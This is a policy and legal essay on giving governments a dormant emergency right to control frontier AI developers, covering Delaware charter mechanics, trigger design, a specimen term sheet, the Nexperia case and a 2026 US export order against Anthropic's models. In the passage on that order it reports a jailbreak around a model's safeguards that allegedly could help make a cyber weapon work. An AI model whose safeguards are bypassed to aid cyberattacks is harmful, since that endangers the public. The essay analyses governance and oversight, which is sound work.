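The charter can give the emergency directors extra votes, so that they can control the board without replacing the sitting directors. If a company has seven directors and the state's share adds three more with three votes each, the emergency directors have 9 of the 16 votes. Under Delaware Code § 141, any reference to a majority of directors then means a majority of the directors' votes. The default quorum for a board meeting is a majority, so the three emergency directors could hold a valid meeting even if the other seven stayed away. The charter should prevent anyone from raising the quorum later.

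This arrangement keeps the people who know the company on the board, where they can argue with the emergency directors and warn them about mistakes. It also makes control simple to return, because the emergency directors' terms end and the original seven carry on.

Sitting directors could instead sign resignations that take effect when the trigger occurs. Delaware law lets a resignation depend on an event, but it expressly allows a conditional resignation to be irrevocable only when it is tied to losing a re-election vote. A director might therefore withdraw an emergency resignation when it was needed. The board could also approve emergency measures in advance, but such a consent has to take effect within 60 days, and a director can revoke it before it takes effect. Because neither arrangement is reliable, the state needs its own directors.

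#### State-named trustees

The third draft adds trustees to a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is attractive because trustees have a duty to the trust's purpose, so a president would find it harder to give orders to them than to an agency. At AIG, the state chose the trustees, and they relied on the New York Fed for much of their information.

It would be slow, though. If the trust has five trustees and decides by majority, the state would have to appoint six more to control it. The new trustees would then have to elect directors, who would need to instruct or replace the chief executive. At Anthropic, where the trust can be sure of only three of the seven board votes, a state that controlled the whole trust could still lose a vote on shutting down a model. The company would therefore have to change its charter as well as the trust agreement.

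#### A statutory power

A statute modelled on bail-in is the strongest of the four options. It could bind a developer that refused to sign anything and give an administrator the powers of the shareholders, the board and the managers at once. Congress could also stop suppliers from cancelling their contracts because the company had changed hands, as British law does for a failing bank. That protection matters to a developer that rents much of its computing capacity. Under a private agreement, the developer would have to renegotiate each contract with its cloud providers, because the agreement would not bind providers that had not signed it.

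The British model does not fully fit AI developers. A bank's shareholders lose their shares in a bail-in because the bank's losses have made the shares nearly worthless, whereas an AI developer's shares could be worth a trillion dollars on the day of the takeover. An AI statute should therefore give the state control of the developer without transferring ownership. Compensation would still be a major question.

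The dormant share is the best of these drafts for a developer willing to sign. It gives the state quick control of the board, takes nothing from shareholders until it is triggered, and lets them keep their shares afterwards. It works better with a short statute that authorises an agency to hold the share and prevents suppliers from leaving. The AIG litigation never settled whether the Federal Reserve could take equity without such authority, and a government should not have to argue that point during an emergency.

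### Choosing the trigger

#### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft have already tried to make legal rights depend on what an AI system can do. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license Microsoft some of its "pre-AGI technologies". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover the systems that followed.

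People could argue for years about whether a system meets that definition, and the companies reportedly turned to a financial test. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in total profits for its earliest investors, according to press reports collected in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). An accountant could apply that test much more easily, but it had little to do with the original idea. A system might outperform people at most work and still lose money, or earn $100 billion from advertising without outperforming them.

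The companies changed the process in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, Microsoft (2025) announced. Verification would have fewer consequences than before:

- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would end.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.
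- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition and process in their AGI clause had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement again. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause. He is probably right, although the announcement never mentions AGI.

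The panel addressed a conflict of interest, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI. But it could only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. A developer that would lose control of its board by declaring that the trigger had been met has the opposite incentive and would never do so, so the body that certifies the trigger must be able to open a case itself.

The parties also agreed to drop the clause before anyone used it. Both were planning large investments, and an uncertain event that could cancel their rights had become a nuisance. A developer that had signed a control right would probably ask officials to drop it too as its models approached the trigger, and those officials might be hoping for investment or campaign support from the company.

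#### Capability findings

Developers already publish findings about how dangerous their models are. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations two days later, and the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

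If that finding had automatically transferred control, the government would have taken over a company that had just reported the danger and restricted access to the capability. The restrictions may have been inadequate, but the finding was about what the model could do, and a decision to take control also depends on whether the company can contain it.

OpenAI could announce that Astra was "Critical" and keep its board. If the same announcement gave the state control of the company, the directors might never make it, so the agreement would need outside testers with a right of access to the models.

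Outside tests also have limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. If a charter set the trigger at 40 hours, a result of "at least 16 hours" would not show whether a model was far below the trigger or well past it.

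As with the Lloyds notes, the measure used in a test can become outdated, so the charter should also specify who can replace the test.

#### False alarms

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when real danger is rare. Suppose 2% of the cases that come up for review are dangerous. The test detects 95% of those, and it also raises an alarm in 5% of the safe cases. In 10,000 reviews the results would be:

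| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Safe | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms, or 28%, are real. If every alarm automatically triggered a takeover, more than two-thirds of takeovers would be mistakes. This share depends heavily on how common dangerous cases are, which nobody knows. If only 0.1% of cases were dangerous, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real.

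A second check makes alarms much more reliable. If every alarm goes to a panel that is as accurate as the test and makes its errors independently, the panel confirms about 180 of the real alarms and about 25 of the false ones, so about 88% of the confirmed cases are real. However, the number of missed dangers rises from 10 to about 20. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because a panel that sees the same evidence as the test will tend to repeat some of its mistakes.

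The response can also be proportionate to the evidence. An alarm could bar the company from releasing the model, moving its weights or deleting records for three days, and control would pass only if the panel confirmed the danger. The 490 false alarms in the example would then cause irritating three-day delays rather than an absurd number of takeovers.

Events such as the theft of a model's weights, or a company's failed attempt to shut down a model, are easier to prove than capabilities, but some of the damage may have happened by then. A reasonable draft uses capability findings to start a review and transfers control only if the panel finds a grave danger that the company cannot or will not contain. Because the panel has discretion over that finding, it needs a deadline. Otherwise it may keep asking for more information in a hard case until the decision no longer matters.

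### Where to put the right in Delaware law

#### The charter

The charter is the safest place for voting rights. Delaware Code § 151 allows these rights to depend on an outside finding, such as the panel's.

The charter should set out the terms itself, rather than refer to another document for them. In *Seavitt v. N-Able* (2024), a Delaware judge considered a charter that made some provisions "subject to" a separate stockholders' agreement. He held that a charter may rely on particular outside facts, such as whether someone has broken an agreement, but cannot import whole provisions from a private contract (Jenkins 2024, *What are “Facts Ascertainable” Outside of a Corporate Charter?*). Charters are public and amendments need a shareholder vote, and the judge thought a private agreement could evade both requirements.

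This is difficult for an AI developer, because publishing the details of a test for dangerous capabilities could help people cheat on it or misuse the information. The charter can probably avoid the problem by making the panel's signed certificate the relevant fact. The charter would then state publicly what the panel must find and what follows, while the testing methods stay confidential.

The charter could also give a special share votes only while an authorised public body holds it, so a buyer or creditor who acquired the share would have no votes. The Delaware Courts opinion in *Colon v. Bumble* upheld a charter that tied voting power to the owner's identity, under which a share normally has one vote but has ten if a named "Principal Stockholder" owns it.

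If the charter lets the board create new series of preferred stock, the directors may be able to create the special share by filing a document with the state, without a shareholder vote. The general definitions in Delaware Code's *Title 8* treat that filing as part of the charter. It would still be wise to ask the shareholders, because they might otherwise sue the directors for giving away control, and because Nasdaq's rules restrict listed companies from issuing new stock that reduces existing shareholders' voting rights. Creating the share is easier for a developer that has not yet listed.

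#### A stockholder agreement

A contract is quicker to put in place than a charter provision because it doesn't need a charter amendment, but it is more fragile. Ken Moelis's veto rights came from a 2014 contract with his investment bank, when he also had 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). Hoggatt and colleagues explain that the Delaware Supreme Court treated the terms as "voidable" because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter, and so ruled that the shareholder's nine-year delay barred the lawsuit.

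That reasoning offers little protection to a new agreement that a shareholder challenges in its first month. The court did not decide whether the terms were valid, and it did not discuss the 2024 amendment to section 122 in substance, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). The reversal spared the company a $6 million legal bill, InvestmentNews reports. Sums like that give shareholders' lawyers a reason to challenge any unusual agreement.

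A new agreement would rely on the amendment, section 122(18). According to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, it permits governance terms that would be lawful in a charter. The bill's text, in *Redline showing revisions against bill form* (2024), sets two conditions that a government could easily miss. First, the other party must be a current or prospective stockholder, so a state with no shares should acquire at least one. Second, a term is unenforceable against the company to the extent that it contradicts the charter.

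The second condition would defeat a side agreement at Anthropic. A contract promising the government a majority of the board would contradict the trust's rights under the charter. Anthropic would have to amend the charter, and the founders have enough votes to block the amendment.

Promises about conduct still belong in a contract. The company can promise access for testers, a three-day standstill after an alarm, and an up-to-date escrow of passwords and documents. A contract also keeps any detailed or sensitive terms out of the public charter.

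#### Emergency bylaws

Section 110 of Delaware's corporate law could also undermine the right when the state may most need it. It lets a board adopt emergency bylaws that override the charter during an attack on the United States, a nuclear disaster or a similar emergency, including some catastrophes that accompany a declared national emergency. The directors who attend a meeting can then form a quorum, whatever the charter requires.

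The provision for emergency bylaws exists so that a company can keep working when its directors are dead or out of reach. But a board that wanted to resist a takeover might try to use it, and the government's own declaration of an emergency could help make it available. A court might well reject such an obvious abuse, but perhaps not within days. The agreement should therefore forbid emergency bylaws that reduce the state's rights. The company could also use the provision to approve in advance a list of people who can act as directors if too few are available for a quorum.

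#### A statute

Federal legislation could override a conflicting charter or contract. A law creating a complete takeover power would be hard to pass, but the shorter statute supporting a dormant share would be less controversial because it would apply only to companies that had signed. The statute could also protect emergency directors from lawsuits over decisions made in good faith and let judges see classified evidence.

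Without such a statute, disputes over the charter or the agreement could go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law and can move quickly. The draft should accept court review and set a short timetable for it, because the Credit Suisse case showed that a clause barring appeals may fail. A government is also likely to write better reasons if it expects a judge to read them within two weeks.

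### Specimen term sheet

The illustrative terms below assume a Delaware developer with seven directors, each with one vote. The numbers are starting points for negotiation, and a lawyer would have to adapt the text to a particular company's charter.

**ILLUSTRATIVE TERM SHEET: EMERGENCY CONTROL SHARE**

| Term | Specimen text |
|---|---|
| Instrument | The company issues one Class S share to a federal agency that Congress has authorised to hold it. The share carries no dividends and, before a certificate, no votes except the consents listed under "Protection". If anyone else acquires the share, it has no votes at all. |
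| Opening a case | The agency, the company, an approved outside tester or any panel member may open a case. For the next 72 hours the company must not release or transfer the model concerned, and it must preserve all records. |
| Trigger | The panel certifies in writing that (a) one of the company's models has caused, or is likely to cause within 30 days, mass casualties or damage above $10 billion, and (b) the company cannot or will not contain the danger. A test result alone is not enough. |
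| Certifier | The panel has five members. The agency chooses two, the company chooses two, and those four choose the chair. None may have worked for either side in the previous two years. If a seat stays empty for 14 days, the chair fills it; if the chair is vacant, the Court of Chancery does. Three votes are enough to certify. If the panel does not certify within 72 hours, the case lapses. |
| Powers | The Class S share elects three emergency directors with three votes each. They may use those votes only to contain the certified danger. This includes securing model weights, suspending training or service, directing computing capacity and replacing officers who obstruct them. They may not sell the company, amend its charter or influence what its models say about politics. |
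| Access | The company keeps passwords, shutdown procedures and a list of all copies of its model weights in escrow, and updates them every month. The escrow agent releases them to the emergency directors when the panel certifies. |
| Duration | Control lasts 30 days. The panel may extend it by 30 days at a time, with four votes, up to a total of 180 days. Any longer period needs an act of Congress. |
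| Payment | The government pays an agreed fee at signing, or provides security services of equal value. It pays nothing for the votes at the trigger. An independent valuer, whom the panel's chair appoints, later decides what the government owes for losses its directors caused. |
| Review | The company may challenge a certificate in the Court of Chancery, and both sides will ask for a decision within 14 days. The emergency directors stay in office unless the court orders otherwise. |
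| Return of control | The emergency directors leave office when the period ends, when three panel members find that the danger has passed, or when a court cancels the certificate. The share becomes dormant again. Within 60 days the agency reports to Congress on how it used its powers. |
| Protection | The company needs the agency's consent to change these terms, adopt emergency bylaws that affect them, merge, reincorporate elsewhere or move model weights outside the group. It must ask its main computing suppliers to waive any right to leave because of a certificate. |
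| Expiry | The company redeems the share for $1 after ten years. The agency may agree to an earlier redemption only after giving Congress 90 days' notice. |

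## Judging whether the right would work when used

The specimen terms could fail in an emergency, even though they might satisfy a lawyer who read them in calm times. The company may be trying to escape them, and the officials who hold the share may have their own aims. Five tests can expose weaknesses before anyone signs, and the specimen does badly on several of them.

### Can the company avoid the trigger?

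A developer that stands to lose control has a reason to postpone a test or keep quiet about the result. A draft fails if the developer can do either without breaking a promise. The specimen fails because, although approved outside testers can open a case, it sets no deadline for giving them access to a new model. Employees could use the model internally for months before the testers see it.

The agreement should require outside tests at fixed points, for example each time the computing power used for training doubles, and again before staff start using the model in their own work. The panel should treat a missing result as an alarm, so that the company gains little by withholding one. Employees who tell the panel about a hidden result also need protection from dismissal and from lawsuits for breaching confidentiality.

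The founders could also set up a separate company, hire the same researchers and train the next model there. The specimen requires consent before model weights leave the group, but it doesn't prevent this or bind the new company. A better draft would require the agency's consent before the developer transfers a large part of its computing contracts or research to another company, and the agency could insist that the other company issue the same share first. Researchers could still resign and join the new company, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. Only a statute that covers every developer above a certain size would close this gap.

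The last way to escape the right is to change the charter, and a clause that forbids harmful amendments may not be enough to prevent this. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), a Delaware judge held that such a clause gave preferred shareholders no vote on a merger that took away their shares. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred shareholders a vote because their clause covered changes made "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The specimen passes this part of the test because it requires the agency's consent to any merger.

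### Does control of the board bring control of the company?

Emergency directors can outvote the rest of the board as soon as they are appointed, but they also need engineers who will follow their instructions and passwords that still work. The Dutch intervention at Nexperia shows how much of a company can stay outside the control of whoever takes over its board and shares.

#### Nexperia

The Dutch company Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's supply of chips (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The order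 also barred changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, business and staff for a year. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) found no criteria in the Act for when a minister may use such powers.

The order gave the government only a veto. A court, the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, changed control of the board the next day, after European managers at Nexperia complained of mismanagement. It suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and moved all but one of Nexperia's shares to a trustee. The Government of the Netherlands (2025) denied any part in these decisions. Just Auto reported that Wingtech objected in its appeal that the rulings came "in a single day" and that the Dutch state had played a role in them. An American government could not count on similar help, because a Delaware court can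 appoint a custodian for a solvent company mainly when its directors or shareholders are deadlocked.

Nexperia's Chinese operations did not follow the new leadership. China blocked exports from the company's plant there in October, and Honda and other carmakers had to halt some production. According to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, headquarters said the Chinese unit was ignoring its instructions, while the unit complained that headquarters had stopped sending it silicon wafers.

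Karremans suspended his order on 19 November 2025 as a gesture of goodwill, after China had begun to allow chip exports again. The court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and upheld Zhang's suspension.

By November 2026 the court-appointed officials accepted that Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries had in effect separated from the group and were under Wingtech's control. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them, and the officials are asking investors whether they would buy a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials themselves proposed leaving it the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny trying to divide Nexperia.

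Dutch and Chinese courts are now issuing conflicting orders. In August a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliate, according to a Wingtech filing described in *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 11 November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reports that Wingtech is suing in China for about $1.2 billion and the return of control. The maximum fine is little more than a quarter of that sum, so Wingtech might reasonably decide to pay it.

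The intervention stopped Wingtech from controlling Nexperia's European technology and management, as the minister said he wanted. It also led to the loss of the Chinese plants, at least for now, because a government and a court supported the people running them.

#### What an AI developer could put out of reach

An AI developer could split much faster than a chipmaker, because a few people can copy model weights but not a factory. A draft is likely to fail this test if the company cannot list every copy of its weights and everyone who can move or delete one. Another bad sign is a foreign subsidiary that can run the company's best model without help from head office.

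The specimen's escrow of passwords is a start, but administrators can change a password the day after they deposit it. An annual drill would be a much better check. Stand-in directors would use the escrowed material to shut down a test service and replace the administrators on its cloud accounts within, say, four hours. The cloud providers should take part, because they can cut off a customer whose staff refuse to cooperate. Data centres are also harder to hide or move than model weights. The think tank R Street argues that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints, and the same is largely true of a control right.

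The state would find it harder to keep the developer's staff than to secure its servers. OpenAI's directors faced this problem in 2023, when most of the company's employees threatened to leave. The state could promise in advance that employees will keep their shares and pay, and agree with the company on a list of possible interim chief executives whom the staff would respect, but employees could still leave. A few dozen cooperative engineers may be enough if the state only wants to shut a model down, but it would need most of the researchers to keep the developer working at the frontier.

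### Would the courts uphold it, and at what price?

The takings clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation", but it seldom stops a takeover that Congress has authorised. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that courts have no reason to block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. An emergency takeover could therefore go ahead before compensation was settled.

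Temporary control can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the company. During the Second World War, the federal government took over coal mines to prevent a strike but left much of the daily work to the existing managers. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking and that the government had to cover losses from a wage increase it had imposed. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had used a commercial laundry for several years, and the Court held that rent was not enough because the owner might also have lost its customers. An AI developer whose model is unavailable for a month could make the same argument about users who switch to a competitor.

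If the danger was extreme, the government would have an argument against paying compensation. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' claim for payment for depots in Manila that the Army had destroyed in 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese. A government that deleted a model to prevent a catastrophe might rely on that case, though judges may be reluctant to extend a wartime rule to a danger that a panel has only forecast.

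#### What advance consent changes

A developer that sells the state a control right has a much weaker complaint when the state uses it. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) shows how much prior notice can matter. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency trade secrets about its pesticides. For some years the law guaranteed that such data would stay confidential, and the Supreme Court held that disclosing data from those years could be a taking. From 1978 companies had notice that the agency might use or disclose what they submitted, so Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after that.

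Investors who buy a developer's shares after its prospectus describes the control right are in a similar position to Monsanto after 1978. The board's consent gives the state some further protection, since the Starr litigation over AIG showed that shareholders may be unable to sue on their own over harm to the company.

Consent has limits, though. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop and described permission to sell the rest as a benefit in return. The Court did not accept that selling raisins was a special privilege. If Congress made the control share a condition of selling AI models at all, a developer could cite *Horne* and argue that it had not agreed voluntarily. Consent also covers only the agreed terms. Credit Suisse's bondholders had accepted a write-off clause, but they are still in court over whether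 its conditions were met.

#### Valuing a company on the day of the trigger

Compensation normally equals the property's market value at the time of the taking. For an AI developer, the finding that triggers the takeover may greatly change that value.

Suppose a developer would be worth $1.6 trillion if it could sell its new model safely and $500 billion if it had to withdraw the model. Investors consider both outcomes equally likely, so the company trades at $1.05 trillion. The panel then certifies that the company cannot contain the model. If investors believe the panel, the value drops to $500 billion before the emergency directors act. Shareholders will want the valuer to use the earlier price and the government will want the later one, a difference of $550 billion. Courts usually ignore changes in value that the government's own project causes, but the panel's finding is also true information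 about the company that would have lowered the price even without a takeover.

Compensation is lower if the state takes control only temporarily and shareholders keep their shares. The valuer must estimate what the shares would have been worth if the emergency directors had not been appointed. If customers and regulators would have forced the company to withdraw the model anyway, the takeover may have cost shareholders almost nothing.

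An unlisted company has no daily share price to start from. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Anthropic's last private funding round valued it at $965 billion. That was well below the $1.5 trillion expected at its listing about six months later.

A draft fails this test if it promises compensation without stating a date and a baseline. The specimen promises payment for losses that the state's directors "caused", which leaves both to be argued over later. A better version would use the average share price over the 30 trading days before the case opened, or the latest annual appraisal if the company is private. It would also require the valuer to assume that the certified danger was real unless a court has cancelled the certificate, and to exclude losses that any competent board would have accepted to contain it. The government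 would then pay mainly for mistakes and for measures that went further than the danger required.

### Would officials use it too late, or for other ends?

Officials will be tempted to delay. If they take over a healthy company by mistake, they will publicly destroy a lot of value, but if they wait, they can always say that the evidence was unclear. Most alarms will also be false if danger is rare. The specimen gives the panel a 72-hour deadline but gives the agency no deadline for opening a case. One fix is to require the agency to explain to a congressional committee, within a week of any serious alarm, why it has not acted. The agency also needs a budget and a list of people who have agreed to serve as emergency directors.

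#### The case against government stakes

R Street makes the opposite complaint, that governments with stakes in companies interfere too much. It argues, mainly from three European cases, that even a small state stake in a technology company leads to stagnation, favouritism and competitive decline.

The German state kept a large stake in Deutsche Telekom after 1996, and the company protected its old copper network while broadband spread faster in Scandinavia. This comparison supports R Street's argument less than it seems to, because Norway's government owns more than half of Telenor and Sweden's is the largest shareholder in Telia. Airbus's A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule, and the leaders of France and Germany bargained over which country would lose jobs. R Street accepts that Airbus also became a real competitor to Boeing. In 2015 the French government spent about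 $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault from 15% to almost 20%, so it could defeat the board's proposal to keep one vote per share.

These governments all held ordinary shares with permanent votes, so the cases are weak evidence about a share that stays dormant until an emergency. The Renault case does show a gap in the specimen. The specimen would not stop the government from also buying ordinary shares and voting them. US Steel is a closer example of what could go wrong, because officials used a power meant for security to keep a plant open.

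R Street's argument about information is harder to answer. People rely on text and advice from AI models when they form their beliefs, so a government with influence over a developer could affect what the public reads. The specimen forbids the emergency directors from influencing models' output about politics. But the agency can open a case on its own, which freezes a release for 72 hours, and nothing prevents it from opening another when the first lapses. An official could use repeated freezes to punish a developer whose models had embarrassed the president. The draft should require new evidence for a second case about the same model, and the agreement of at least one panel member the agency did not choose.

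Besides the risk of censorship, command over a frontier developer could help a president carry out illegal orders. He needs the cooperation of many soldiers, analysts and officials, some of whom will refuse such orders. The developer's AI systems could do part of their work, including surveillance and cyberattacks, leaving fewer people in a position to refuse.

#### The order against Fable and Mythos

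The US government has already shown that it can exert considerable power over an AI developer without owning any shares in it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

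According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen the technique reveal a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said that other public models could find them too. But David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could help to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. An agreement that lets outside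 testers open a case should therefore make them disclose such interests.

The order rested on export law. The department can send a company a private letter saying that a particular export needs a licence, without first going through public rulemaking. Just Security notes that the department has done this fairly often for chip sales to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

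The letter's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but applied to foreigners of every nationality. According to the essay, letting someone use a model also may not count as exporting it, because the user receives answers but not the weights. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible on its face but thought a ban on all foreign access would be hard to justify unless Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

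The department eased the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had pledged to deter and address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The order was very fast, but officials could use it only to stop something, not to secure the weights or direct the company's engineers. By its terms, it did not restrict American users. It could also have slowed a repair, because it barred foreign researchers at Anthropic from the models they might have needed to fix.

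Opening a case under the specimen over the same alarm would have stopped Anthropic from releasing or transferring the model. But Fable was already public, and the specimen has no provision for withdrawing a model during the review. If Sacks was right about the danger, that is a serious defect. The panel's chair should have the power to suspend a released model for 72 hours on written evidence. If Anthropic was right, the panel would have refused to certify a few minor flaws as a threat of mass casualties or $10 billion of damage, and Fable would have been back within three days instead of nearly three weeks.

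#### Whether the safeguards answer the critics

Supporters of a control right have four main replies to the fear of abuse, and the June order is a useful check on each.

Narrow powers would have helped, because the letter covered all foreign nationals and every use of the models. But a phrase such as "contain the danger" can be read very broadly, so the draft should list forbidden acts as well as permitted ones.

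Independent certification deals more directly with suspicions about motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order. Even if the order was justified, outsiders could not tell whether the security concern or the quarrel had motivated it. A panel with two members chosen by the company could have examined the jailbreak and published its conclusion.

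The usefulness of court review depends on its speed. A customer filed a lawsuit on 23 June, and the order was no longer in force a week later. The specimen's 14-day timetable is quick for a court, but emergency directors could do most of what they wanted in that time. A judge therefore also needs the power to suspend them within a day or two.

Automatic expiry is most useful when officials want to keep control. SAN's *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after historic Trump administration order* reports that an official told Axios the models would remain locked until the government's own security was stronger, perhaps for a few weeks. Under the specimen, officials would have needed four of the panel's five votes to keep control past 30 days.

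These safeguards would apply only to the new right, so officials who found the panel inconvenient could send another export letter instead. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process, and Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards. To prevent this workaround, a law that authorises the control share should require officials to go to the panel before using export controls against the same model, or within days of doing so.

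### Is advance agreement better than an emergency law?

A government could also forgo an advance agreement and legislate when the emergency comes. Britain did this for steel. In early 2025 Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, said that its two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe were losing about £700,000 a day, and it stopped buying enough raw material to keep them running. A furnace that cools down is very difficult to restart. Parliament returned from its Easter break on Saturday 12 April and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act the same day.

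The Act lets the business secretary order a steel company to keep its equipment in use. If the company refuses, officials can enter the site by force and take over the equipment. People who disobey can go to prison for up to two years. Jingye kept its shares, but the government got raw materials to Scunthorpe in time to keep the furnaces lit.

This is good evidence that a parliament can create a power of command almost overnight. But the case was unusually easy because ministers had weeks of warning, the furnaces couldn't be moved, and the workers wanted the government to succeed. Recalling Parliament to debate an AI developer would give its managers a day's notice, plenty of time to copy model weights. Haste also left gaps in the Act, which has no expiry date and left compensation to later regulations.

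American law makes such a rescue harder. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress to do so. Congress can move quickly, but in 2008, with the financial system close to collapse, it took about two weeks to pass the Treasury's rescue plan, and the House voted it down once.

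The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct some of what a company does, but not replace its board or run it. He can make companies accept government orders and put them ahead of other customers', allocate materials and facilities for national defence, and demand information. In 2020 President Trump used the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators. President Biden's 2023 executive order used its information powers to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests, until Trump revoked the order in 2025. The president could perhaps also use the Act to direct computing capacity to a public body. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and most of the remaining powers are temporary, so a drafter should check which of them Congress has renewed.

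| | June 2026 export order | Defense Production Act | Steel Industry Act | Specimen control share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | President or a delegate | Business secretary | A five-member panel |
| Company's consent | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Given in advance |
| What the company must do | Deny foreign nationals access to a model | Put government orders first, supply information | Keep steelmaking equipment in use | Whatever is necessary to contain the certified danger |
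| Time limit | No fixed date reported | Congress must renew most powers | None | 30 days, extendable to 180 |

A state can take control faster under an advance agreement than by passing new legislation. The agreement also allows preparations that must be made before an emergency, such as a drill and an up-to-date list of where the model weights are. Both sides know the terms beforehand, and investors can take them into account when they buy.

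Investors will want something in return for accepting the right. Suppose they see a 2% chance each year that the state takes control, and expect a takeover on agreed terms to cost shareholders 20% of the company's value. The expected loss is 0.4% a year, or $4 billion for a company worth $1 trillion, and the developer would pay for it through a lower share price or higher borrowing costs. However, investors already face the risk of a takeover without an agreement. If that is equally likely and would cost them 30%, their expected loss is $6 billion a year, so the agreement saves them $2 billion a year. But if having the power ready makes officials twice as likely to use it, the expected loss under the agreement rises to $8 billion a year, and investors would be better off without it. Limits on misuse of the power therefore affect the company's financing costs as well as the public's freedom.

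Developers might also hide results or move research abroad. Regular outside tests reduce the risk of hidden results. Moving is costly for a company that depends on American data centres, chips and staff, though the company could start by moving one small team and a copy of the weights. The developers most willing to sign are also likely to be the most careful, so the state would have no right over those it has more reason to worry about.

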